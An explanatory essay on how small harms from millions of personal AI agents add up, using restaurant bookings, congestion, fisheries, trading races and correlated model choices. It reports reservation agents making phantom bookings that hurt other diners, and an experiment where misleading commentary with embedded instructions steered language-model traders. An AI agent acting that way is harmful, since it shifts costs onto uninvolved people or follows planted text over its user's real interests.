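# How small harms add up when millions of AI agents each serve one user

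## What are aggregate externalities, and how do negligible harms add up?

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The usual examples are factory smoke, which is a harm, and a neighbour's vaccination, which is a benefit. An aggregate externality is the sum of the externalities of many separate decisions. Each contribution can be too small to notice, like the exhaust from one car, even when the sum pollutes a city's air.

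Software now makes some of these decisions. A user-serving agent is an AI system that acts for one person, and its makers and users judge it by how well it meets that person's goals. Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal, who here is the user. The provider is the company that trains or runs the agent and sets its default behaviour.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a table for four on Friday evening. The agent checks twenty restaurants' booking pages every five minutes for two hours, reserves a table at two of them while the user decides, and cancels one shortly before dinner. The user eats well, and hardly anyone loses enough to complain about. But the booking systems have answered nearly 500 requests, one restaurant has a table it may not fill, and four other people have gone elsewhere because it looked full.

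Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings because these get their users more confirmed seats. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, pricing algorithms react to demand that does not exist, and hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty. The paper argues a position and reports no measurements, but its scenario isolates the difficulty, which is that the harm occurs even though every system does its assigned job without error.

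### The personal agents of late 2026

Agents that could do this sort of errand became a mass consumer product in the second half of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel and negotiate for its user. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks before sending an email or making a purchase. According to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts and that about 25% of them used Muse on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million people a day. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reported that shopping was the most common use, and that Meta was building computing capacity with the aim of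 serving more than a billion people over the next few years.

OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, on September 29. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes how each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working on a project after the user's session ends. By December, OpenAI had added dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan but had given no date for free accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses such as reserving restaurants, ordering groceries and continuously monitoring apartment listings across several websites. The user approves every purchase. A dot can also detect that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and start a refund request under the shop's price-match policy.

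Several rivals offer or are preparing something similar. Shivam writes that Google's Gemini Spark works across Google services even when the user's device is off. Exame's *Por que OpenAI, Apple e Meta estão de olho nos agentes pessoais* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok Bot in August and that Apple was rebuilding its assistant Siri. It also describes OpenClaw, an open-source tool that advanced users adopted to manage inboxes, book restaurants and check in for flights. Von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, adds Microsoft's Copilot to the list.

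Anthropic's Claude Duet was at an earlier stage. In October it was a research preview with a waiting list for paying US subscribers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Anthropic designed it for professionals and small-business owners, and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* rated it less capable than Muse or dots at personal errands such as reservations.

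### Whose goals the agent serves

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that this leaves open which people. They call a system directly aligned when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and note that these can be different parties. For example, a provider builds a personal agent and a user gives it errands. From here on, "direct alignment" means alignment with the user.

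An agent that maximises its user's benefit can make people worse off overall. Suppose holding two tables gives the user $3.00 worth of convenience but costs other people $2.00, while holding one gives the user $2.50 and costs others nothing. The agent holds two, because $3.00 is more than $2.50. Counting everyone, holding two is worth only $1.00, so holding one would be better. The agent gains its user 50 cents at a cost of $2.00 to others because its objective doesn't include that $2.00. A more capable agent would find such gains more often.

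The usual safeguards do little about this. Meta describes a system in which a second agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, all of Muse's actions are recorded, and Muse cannot see payment details. These measures protect the user from her own agent. An approval prompt goes to the person who stands to gain from the purchase, and she may know no more than the agent does about how the purchase harms others.

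An operator may care about other people, and for Korinek and Balwit, direct alignment covers effects on third parties exactly as far as she does. In one of their examples, a developer's recommendation model raises engagement on a social network but also increases political polarisation. The harm to society is the same whether or not the developer minds it, but Korinek and Balwit classify the two cases differently. If he finds out and carries on, they call it a failure of social alignment. If the polarisation dismays him, they call it a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

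Agents need not avoid every cost to others. Korinek and Balwit hold that society should weigh externalities properly, which seldom means cutting them to zero, and they count benefits too. An agent that notices a late cancellation and fills the table, for example, benefits the restaurant. Some costs to one person are also gains to another. When an agent takes the last cheap seat on a flight, the next traveller pays more, but the airline receives that money. Economists call effects that work through prices pecuniary externalities. Korinek and Balwit include them, with falling wages as their example, and they can greatly affect how money is distributed. In a simple competitive market, however, they mostly move money from one person to another, whereas an empty restaurant table is a loss because nobody gets the dinner. Any estimate of an aggregate externality has to separate the two to avoid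 counting transfers as losses.

People also do not always agree on what weight to apply. Korinek and Balwit observe that members of a society agree on how to rank some outcomes and disagree about others, so social preferences give only a partial ordering. Society permits some harms to third parties. Two firms that compete fiercely damage each other, but Korinek and Balwit still regard the firms' AI systems as aligned at the level of society, as long as the systems follow the law and the wider norms that society agrees on. By the same reasoning, an agent that gets the last free table first has probably done nothing that society objects to, though reserving a second table and leaving it empty is harder to defend.

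### The cost of one more decision

A user-serving agent leaves out the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more decision does to everyone else. artint.info's *Social Impact*, part of an online AI textbook, gives an example with 100 people who can each drive or walk. Driving gives the driver 10 units of benefit and does 100 units of damage to the environment, shared equally, so each person bears 1 unit. Walking gives the walker 1 unit of benefit and does no damage.

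Driving leaves each person with 9 units, which is 10 minus their own 1-unit share of the damage, while walking leaves them with 1. Each person is therefore better off driving, whatever the other 99 do. When all of them drive, they gain 1,000 units but do 10,000 units of damage, a net loss of 9,000, or 90 per person. Had they all walked, each would have gained 1. Each drive does 99 units of damage to other people, which is its marginal external cost, and the textbook notes that a tax of 99 per drive would make walking the better choice for everyone. It also explains that nobody can simply look up this figure in a real case because some of the damage lies far in the future or in other countries, so the figure depends on how much weight people give to later years and to strangers.

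Clean air is a commons, meaning a resource that many can use, that is hard to fence off, and that each use leaves less of for others. In this example, every drive does the same damage as the one before. Harm can also grow in other ways, and the effect of an extra million agents depends heavily on how it grows. The three cases that follow use invented round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Harm in proportion to use

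Suppose each decision an agent makes gains its user $0.10 and costs other people a total of $0.15. If that cost is spread evenly over a million people, each of them loses 0.000015 cents, which no one could detect. But if agents make 100 million such decisions a day, users gain $10 million and other people lose $15 million, a net loss of $5 million a day. If the same million people bear the cost every time, each of them loses $15 a day.

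If the external cost were $0.05 per decision instead of $0.15, the 100 million decisions would still do $5 million of harm a day, but users would gain $10 million, for a net benefit of $5 million. In the linear case, scale multiplies benefit and harm equally, so the decisions are bad on balance only if each one costs others more than the $0.10 it gains the user. A large total harm is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that agents do more harm than good. It does indicate how much is at stake if the balance is negative, and how much the losers have lost, which may matter even if the balance is positive.

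The 100 million figure is a guess about the future. To reach it, Muse's 2.5 million daily users would each have to delegate 40 such decisions. If Meta filled its planned capacity of a billion people and a quarter of them used the agent on a given day, one decision each would exceed it.

### Harm that rises faster than use

Congestion behaves differently. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou discussed two roads between the same two places, and later writers added numbers to his example. One road is wide and always takes 60 minutes. The other is short but narrow, and takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. If a tenth of them use it, the trip takes 6 minutes; if everybody does, it takes 60.

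Each driver sees that the narrow road never takes longer than the wide one and usually takes less, so they all choose it, and the trip takes everyone 60 minutes. If the drivers had split evenly, the average would have been 45 minutes, because half would have taken 30 minutes and the other half still 60. But the even split does not last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the wide road can save almost 30 minutes by switching.

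If there are 10,000 drivers in all, each additional car on the narrow road adds 0.36 seconds (60 minutes divided by 10,000) to the trip of every other driver there, a delay no driver would notice. But when nearly everyone takes that road, the extra car delays about 10,000 people, who together lose about an hour. The table shows what happens as the narrow road fills.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Their travel time | Delay that one more driver causes to all others together | Average travel time over both roads |
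|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 min | about 6 min | 54.6 min |
| 2,500 | 15 min | about 15 min | 48.75 min |
| 5,000 | 30 min | about 30 min | 45 min |
| 7,500 | 45 min | about 45 min | 48.75 min |
| 10,000 | 60 min | about 60 min | 60 min |

This harm is convex, meaning that each extra unit of use does more damage than the last. Each driver who joins the narrow road delays everyone else on it by the same 0.36 seconds, but the number of people delayed grows. Until there are 5,000 drivers on the road, a newcomer saves more time than he takes from the others, and after that he takes more than he saves. With 7,500 cars on the road, a driver who switches to it gains 15 minutes and takes about 45 from the others, but he notices only the gain. Philosophers disagree about whether a delay of 0.36 seconds per person can make his choice wrong.

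Here, unlike in the linear case, scale can turn a good decision into a bad one. The first thousand drivers were right by any standard to take the narrow road. Anyone who studied them and found a six-minute trip with hardly any delay would have had good grounds to recommend the road, but would have been wrong about the ten-thousandth driver by a factor of ten. Many queues behave similarly. When a booking system has plenty of spare capacity, an extra request causes almost no delay for others, but on a busy evening the same request makes everyone behind it wait longer.

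### Harm past a limit

Resources that renew themselves can tolerate use up to a point. A stock of fish, for example, might have a capacity of 1,000 units and a growth rate of 0.4. In the standard model, called logistic growth, the stock regrows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/1000) units each round, where S is its current size. Growth is slow when the stock is small, because there are few fish to breed, and slow again near capacity, because there is little room. It peaks at half capacity, where 500 units produce 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 new units, the most the stock can regrow in one round.

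One hundred agents can therefore take 1 unit each per round indefinitely, provided the stock does not fall below 500. If they take 1.1 units each, they remove 110 units per round while at most 100 grow back, so the stock shrinks. Starting from 500, it falls by 2% to 490 after the first round, and more than three quarters of it remains after ten rounds. The decline speeds up because a smaller stock regrows less, and in the twenty-second round too little is left for every agent to take 1.1 units.

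Whether an extra tenth of a unit per agent destroys the stock depends on how many agents there are. If 80 agents each take 1 unit, a healthy stock settles at about 724, and if each takes 1.1, it settles at about 673. With 100 agents, the same 10% increase wipes out the stock. No single agent among the 100 could have detected this from its own effect. If only one agent took the extra tenth, the stock would shrink by an extra tenth of a unit in the first round, far less than the difference between a good season and a bad one in any real fishery. Researchers have since put language-model agents in charge of similar simulated stocks.

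The best-known account of the problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. He described a pasture open to all, on which each herder gains the full value of one more animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder adds animals and the pasture fails. Hardin concluded that people would have to agree to coerce one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by documenting communities that had kept shared resources in good condition for centuries without a central authority or dividing them into private plots. One Swiss village, for example, let nobody send more cows to the common alp than he could feed through the winter. The communities that succeeded tended to know who had a right to use the resource, make their own rules, watch one another and punish offenders mildly at first.

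Ostrom's cases show that people can avoid overuse, but also how much they needed in order to do it. The Swiss villagers, for example, could count each other's cows. Two agents that reserve tables for strangers usually have no way to know about each other or to agree on a limit.

### What AI may change

All of these harms happen without AI. People have long held two restaurant tables, crowded Pigou's road, and ruined shared pastures and fisheries. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, makes the general point that agents that each act rationally in their own interest can together produce an outcome none of them wants, and that making each AI system reliable is not enough to prevent it. If user-serving agents make aggregate externalities worse, it must be because they differ in some way from human consumers with the same wishes.

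The most obvious way agents could make small harms add up is by making more decisions. A person looking for an apartment checks the listings a few times a day and gets tired of it, whereas a dot can watch several websites around the clock. When an errand takes no effort, the user may ask for many that she would never have run herself. Speed may matter as well. Trivedi and colleagues observe that developers can change an AI system's behaviour in days, while laws, routines and social norms take weeks, months or years to adjust. A village that had generations to work out its grazing rule might have managed less well if the herd had doubled overnight.

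Agents may also resemble one another more than people do. Ten thousand drivers will not all pick the same narrow road at the same moment, because their temperaments differ, but ten thousand copies of one model given the same request might. That would matter little where each agent adds the same amount of harm. It would matter a great deal where each additional agent adds more harm than the last, or where harm starts once a limit is passed.

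Von Thun warns that a few companies may come to run the agents most people rely on, and that coordinated purchases or investments could then threaten financial stability. But this concentration also puts those companies in a position to limit the combined effect of their agents' actions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic does not let Claude Duet trade stocks or move money between accounts, even when the user approves. A default like this applies to every user of the product at once, whereas no one has ever been able to set such a rule for ten million separate shoppers.

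## What changes when people delegate their choices to machines?

The effort of running an errand limits how much the errand burdens other people. Someone who wants a cheaper hotel room, for example, gives up after spending an evening trying five or six hotels. Agents remove that limit, and they act faster than the people who might notice that something has gone wrong.

### Cheaper errands, and more of them

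Economists call the effort and expense of using a market "transaction costs". These include finding out prices, negotiating, and checking that the other side keeps its word. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do most of this work at very low cost. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain much of how firms organise themselves.

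Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take over errands that people now do themselves or pay others to do, and to run errands that nobody would have attempted. For example, an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental, and keep many such negotiations going at once, because none of them takes up a person's time.

This second effect resembles what economists call a rebound. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Transport planners call it induced demand when a faster road attracts trips people would not otherwise have made. Sometimes the rebound exceeds the saving. William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

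Job applications show how the extra errands agents run can burden other people. Suppose 100 people want 100 similar jobs, and each has the energy to write 5 applications. The average employer receives 5. If agents write the applications and everyone sends 50, the average employer receives 50, but there are still only 100 jobs. An applicant who sent 50 while the others sent 5 would have had an advantage, but that advantage disappears when everyone sends 50, and employers have ten times as much to read.

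Shahidi and colleagues warn of this flood of applications and add that it makes the right candidate harder to pick. Few people used to write a careful letter for a job they did not want, so employers could treat a careful letter as a sign of interest. They learn much less from a letter that takes no effort to send. Shahidi and colleagues also cite evidence that help with writing applications can raise hiring rates significantly, so each applicant still has a good reason to use the software.

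Markets had problems with congestion before AI. Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel prize for his work on market design, listed it among the three failures that a marketplace must manage. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites him and research on matching platforms, where too many applications reduced welfare (everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs) and limiting or redirecting them restored it.

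*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, reports a simulation of a market in which customers look for contractors to do jobs that range from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer has hidden weights, which add up to 1, for how much they care about each of six contractor attributes. To value a match, the simulation multiplies the contractor's score on each attribute by the customer's weight, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of searching. A match forms only if it is good enough for both sides.

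In a small market, language models reading free text worked out what customers wanted better than standard forms did, and matches improved. The essay reports that once every customer had their own agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

In the simulation, 100 requests brought 48 replies, but 500 requests brought only 10. If the contractors had kept sending 48 replies, they would have answered about 10% of the 500 requests. The extra requests therefore reduced the number of replies as well as spreading them more thinly, which makes the harm in this model steeply convex. How steep it would be in a real market is unknown, because the result depends on how the simulation treats a contractor with a full inbox, and a real contractor might use an agent to sort the messages. Adding prices to the simulation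 recovered most of the lost welfare.

### What 43 households did with a chauffeur

An experiment with cars gives better evidence about how people behave when effort disappears. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used chauffeurs to imitate fully self-driving cars, which private buyers could not get in 2019. They gave 43 households in the Sacramento region of California a driver for 60 hours a week, 34 of them for one week and nine for two. The driver used the household's own car and could run errands with nobody else on board. Households paid for fuel, tolls and parking, but not for the driver.

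The researchers tracked every car in each household with a GPS device and most of the adults with a phone app. They then compared the chauffeur weeks with the weeks before and after.

| Change in the chauffeur weeks | All trips | Leaving out trips with only the chauffeur in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | +60% | +33% |
| Number of trips, by any means of travel | +25% | +3% |
| Trips of 20 miles or more | +75% | +50% |

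The 3% is too small to distinguish from chance. People therefore made hardly any more trips than before. They travelled farther, partly because they took the car instead of public transport, and the car drove around empty. Empty trips made up 47.5% of the additional miles. (The summary of the study says more than half, but its detailed results reach that share only by including trips for friends, relatives and children.)

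Most of the empty miles came from driving to pick someone up or returning home. Some commuters sent the car home from downtown Sacramento because parking there was scarce and expensive. They saved a parking fee and did not have to sit in traffic on the car's trip home, but other drivers had one more car in front of them.

Much of the extra travel was valuable. Miles driven rose by 121% in retired people's households, and several older participants said they could now go out at night or visit places they would never have driven to. One participant with a disability, who had relied on public transport, halved an hour-long commute.

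An earlier pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area produced a larger headline figure. *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect of Self-Driving Cars* (Brasuell, 2019) reported an 83% rise in driving. Harb and colleagues put it at 82%, but their figure covers only the chauffeured car. In Sacramento, the chauffeured cars travelled 114% more miles, while the households drove their other cars 53% less. Counting only what an agent does, and not what its user has stopped doing, will overstate the increase in the same way.

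The 60% increase could be too high or too low. The participants were volunteers, 88% had a university degree, and two thirds said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. A third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week. Leaving out trips that started or ended outside the region lowers the increase to 44%. But 70% said they would have used a real self-driving car more, and some had skipped trips because they didn't want to inconvenience the driver. Route Fifty's *Driverless Cars Won’t Be Good for the Environment* (2022) describes interviews with 36 owners of partly automated cars, who said they took more long trips and minded traffic less. This evidence comes from real automation, but it relies on drivers' memories.

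The chauffeur most resembles a software agent in how it changed the effort and price of a trip. It removed the effort but left the cost in money unchanged, much as an agent on a flat monthly subscription does for an extra errand. The experiment also suggests that growth is likely to come from requests that no human reads, which are the software equivalent of trips by an empty car. An agent won't make anyone eat two dinners on a Friday, but it may send dozens of these requests for each dinner.

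We can't use the size of this effect to predict how much agents would increase requests. A household's car can be in only one place at a time, but a provider can run many copies of an agent at once, so requests could grow by far more than 60%. Congestion could also limit the growth, but 43 households were too few to crowd Sacramento's roads. If everyone had a chauffeur, some people would stay at home because of the traffic, and a clogged booking system might similarly discourage some users of agents.

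### Harm before anyone corrects it

Speed matters because people correct a harm only after they notice it. If decisions arrive at a steady rate and each does the same damage, the total is easy to calculate:

harm before correction = harm per decision × decisions per day × days until someone notices and stops it

In a hypothetical example, a flaw in an AI travel agent's programming makes it choose flights that emit 1 kg more CO2 per booking than equally good alternatives. At 1 million bookings a day, the flaw would add 1,000 tonnes of CO2 a day, or 30,000 tonnes if nobody noticed for 30 days. A human travel agent with the same habit who made 20 bookings a day would add 600 kg over the same 30 days.

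The delay matters even more while use is growing. If bookings started at 1 million a day and rose by 5% each day, the total would be about 66,000 tonnes after 30 days and about 354,000 tonnes after 60. Doubling the delay would make the total more than five times as large. A new product may grow nearly that fast in its first weeks, but it could not sustain that rate.

No passenger would complain about a kilogram of CO2, so nobody would discover the problem sooner through complaints. Somebody would have to add up the bookings and compare them with what the AI agent could have chosen. Automation would then help, because the provider could correct every agent with one update. The same number of bookings would take 50,000 human travel agents, each of whom would have to change a habit. The update would not remove the CO2 already emitted, however, whereas a restaurant table that an AI agent held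 by mistake is free again the next evening.

### Races on the stock exchange

Financial firms delegated much of their trading to machines long before consumers had AI agents, and exchanges record the time of every message to a fraction of a second. Financial markets are therefore the best-measured case of small costs incurred at high speed.

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and public news then makes the share worth £10.01. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. They all have the same information, and the exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first wins. Economists call this a latency race, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

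*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could also see the losers of each race.

An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, and the races cost 42 pence for every £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues write that ordinary households need not worry about this cost when planning their savings. But they estimate that it totals about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from London trading in 2015,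 with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

Much of that money is a transfer from slower traders to faster ones. The waste is what firms spend to win it, including on microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next to exchanges. A firm gains from speed only if others are slower, so when every firm doubles its speed, the prize stays the same and the spending is wasted. The risk of losing a race also leads firms to offer investors worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut this part of the cost of trading by 17%. They also say that the move from human to electronic trading clearly lowered trading costs overall, even with the races.

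High-frequency traders, the firms that run these races, also took part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Chilton (2010), a member of the US commission that regulates contracts tied to share indexes, says in his statement *Crash Cart* that an investment firm used a program that afternoon to sell 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion, tied to the S&P 500. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

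High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades all counted as volume, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells faster when volume rises.

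The contract's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to extracts from the same report published in Mother Jones (2010). An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices soon rebounded. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) puts the temporary loss across the market at about $1 trillion and says trading algorithms probably made it worse. The cause is still disputed. Chilton wrote that there was no single culprit, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry.

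The five-second pause was possible because the contract traded on one exchange, which could detect the fall and stop it. No such exchange exists for restaurant tables or apartment viewings. If agents flooded those markets, each business would see only its own share of the requests.

### Shoppers' agents against companies' agents

*When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how the AI agent Muse found the columnist a cheaper internet plan. Muse also offered to phone his provider and ask for the retention team, whose job is to stop customers from leaving. Companies can use agents too, and the columnist warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses.

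Suppose an internet provider charges $60 a month and gives $10 off to any customer who phones, with each call taking up $2 worth of staff time. The first customer whose agent calls every month saves $10 a month. If every customer's agent calls, the company loses $12 per customer each month, so it raises the list price to $72 to make up the loss. Customers with agents now pay $62, which is $2 more than before they all started haggling, and anyone without an agent pays $72. The extra $2 covers staff time for calls that, taken together, save customers nothing. The company could use its own agent to answer the calls and cut the $2 to a few cents, but a customer without an agent would still pay about $10 more than everyone else.

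Haggling can also destroy deals. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that AI agents make such negotiators easy to create. Suppose a buyer values a used bicycle at $100 and the seller would part with it for $60, so a sale creates $40 of benefit to share. If each tells an agent to reject any deal that gives them less than $30 of that benefit, no price satisfies both, so the sale doesn't happen and the $40 is lost. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a "race to the bottom" in which everyone sets ever tougher instructions.

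Companies may also make their offers harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to hide their true prices in more sophisticated ways, and platforms to design pages that influence agents the way today's pages influence people. In *The economics of agents* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen adds that suppliers may collude through their agents, perhaps without intending to. He expects some prices to rise gradually, then drop suddenly when the collusion breaks down.

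### The searches and trips that agents save

Cowen's post mostly consists of a more hopeful argument by Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison argues that companies already outwit inattentive customers, for example by selling overpriced insurance at the end of a booking, and that personal agents would make the contest more equal. If every purchase had ten hours of research behind it, he suggests, companies would gain more from improving their products and less from getting noticed. However, customers who remember to cancel subscriptions would lose some of the subsidy they now get from those who forget.

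Searching can also help people other than the searcher, which is a positive externality. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which consumers inspect products and their feedback adds to the information available in the market. Agents can replace a phone call, or catch a problem that a diner would otherwise discover only when the food arrives. They also make it easier to collect and summarise other customers' experiences.

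Whether agents reduce total use depends on how much they save per errand and how many more errands people ask for. Suppose a family drives 30 km between three shops to find a pushchair, and an agent that checks the stock first cuts this to 10 km. Total driving rises if the family makes more than three times as many such trips. In Sacramento, the cars of families with children covered 10% fewer miles with people in them during the chauffeur weeks, but 18% more miles in total, including empty trips.

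Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger, and Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect of agents on welfare an empirical question. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers because it made prices so easy to compare, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely did not happen.

The effect of delegating probably depends on the errand. An agent that finds a good restaurant with empty tables benefits both its user and the restaurant. But if an agent checks a full restaurant every few seconds to grab a cancelled table first, it mostly changes who eats there, and it sends many extra requests to do so.

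## What happens when agents acting for different people choose alike?

When people choose for themselves, many of their mistakes cancel out, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. Their behaviour is then correlated, so agents acting for different people make the same choice more often than independent choosers would. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when one model, or several very similar ones, makes many of the decisions of a certain kind.

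### A small correlation in a large crowd

Suppose a million agents each choose between two roads and are equally likely to take either. If they choose independently, the share on the first road typically differs from 50% by about 0.05 percentage points, or 500 agents. A standard formula shows how correlation changes this:

variance of the average choice = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of agents, and σ² is the variance of one agent's choice, which measures how unpredictable it is. The average correlation between two agents' choices is ρ (rho), which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same. The formula adds σ² for each agent and 2ρσ² for each pair of agents to get the variance of the total. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs, so even a small average correlation accounts for most of the variance.

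The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same. With a million agents and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 10,000 times what it would be if they chose independently. The typical swing is the square root of the variance, so it is about 100 times as large. The share on the first road typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points, or 50,000 agents. The correlation would be hard to notice by comparing two agents, because the two would agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

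When harm is proportional to the number of agents that act, correlation between their choices makes the total harm vary more but does not change the average. Suppose 100 agents each have a 50% chance of sending a request to a booking system on a given evening. Independent agents send about 50 requests every evening, whereas perfectly correlated agents send 100 on half the evenings and none on the rest. If each request costs other people 10 cents, both groups do an average of $5 of harm per evening.

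Now suppose the harm is convex and equals 0.1 cents times the square of the number of requests. Independent agents do about $2.53 of harm per evening. Correlated agents do $10 of harm on half the evenings and none on the others, averaging $5. The average of a squared number equals the square of its average plus its variance, so more variance means more expected harm for the same average number of requests.

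Whether correlation makes overload more frequent depends on the system's limit. If the booking system fails at more than 60 requests, independent agents crash it on about 2% of evenings and correlated agents on 50%. If it fails at more than 40, independent agents crash it on 97% of evenings and correlated agents still on 50%. So when a resource is too small for average demand, correlation can make overload less frequent. But it also makes each overload worse. With a limit of 40, correlated agents exceed it by 60 requests, while independent agents usually exceed it by about 10.

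### Traders that read the same commentary

To measure how correlated real models are, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market situations and recorded what each would buy or sell. A sensible trader buys when a share's price is below its underlying value and sells when it is above, so the researchers removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value, and compared what remained.

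The remainder was correlated between models, and more strongly between those that scored higher on general tests of ability. Coming from the same company had no detectable effect. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs carry less information than 21 independent observations would. They are also too few to rule out an effect of coming from the same company.

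The variance of this remaining behaviour was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010. This floor is the ρσ² in the formula, so the average correlation was about 0.5, far above the 0.01 in the example of the two roads. Individual agents would probably be less alike, because Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model per situation, which removes some of the randomness that would distinguish one agent from another.

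Correlation can also improve a market. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the others were language models, all of one kind in each market. As the models' share of the traders grew, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were models, the gap between price and value averaged about 1.3 to 2.1. The models agreed with one another and were right, so their trades corrected the price quickly.

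The researchers then showed every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only models trading, the average gap rose to five to seven times the gap that random traders alone produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in these markets, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models tested with neutral commentary had done so every time.

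The misleading commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures obedience. It is still relevant to personal agents because they read many of the same web pages. Someone who plants a false claim or an instruction on a popular page might influence many of them at once. Mixing models from different companies would not fully solve this. Ross and colleagues explain that mixing can dilute the similarity that comes from shared training, but not the similarity that comes from reading the same text.

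### Two roads and one sentence of warning

Agents can also crowd a resource when nobody has misled them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of agents commute every day on two identical roads. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip on it lasts 20 + 80 × n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and if all of them take the same road, the trip takes 100 minutes. With a share p of the drivers on one road, the average over both roads is:

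average travel time = 60 + 160 × (p − ½)²

The harm is convex because p is squared, so variation in p raises the average time. If 50 drivers each flip a fair coin independently, the variance of p is 0.25/50 = 0.005, which adds 0.8 minutes and brings the average to 60.8 minutes. With a correlation of 0.1 between the flips, the average would be 64.7 minutes.

In the main experiment, each of the 50 drivers was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent the rules and a record of its own road choices and travel times for the past five days, and instructed it to consider how others might react to the same information. They varied only the daily broadcast that all the agents received, and ran each version ten times, for 60 days each time.

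| Daily broadcast | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | Too many moved to the road that had been faster |
| A tip naming yesterday's less-crowded road | 64 min | Split fairly evenly |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | About 96% used the same road |

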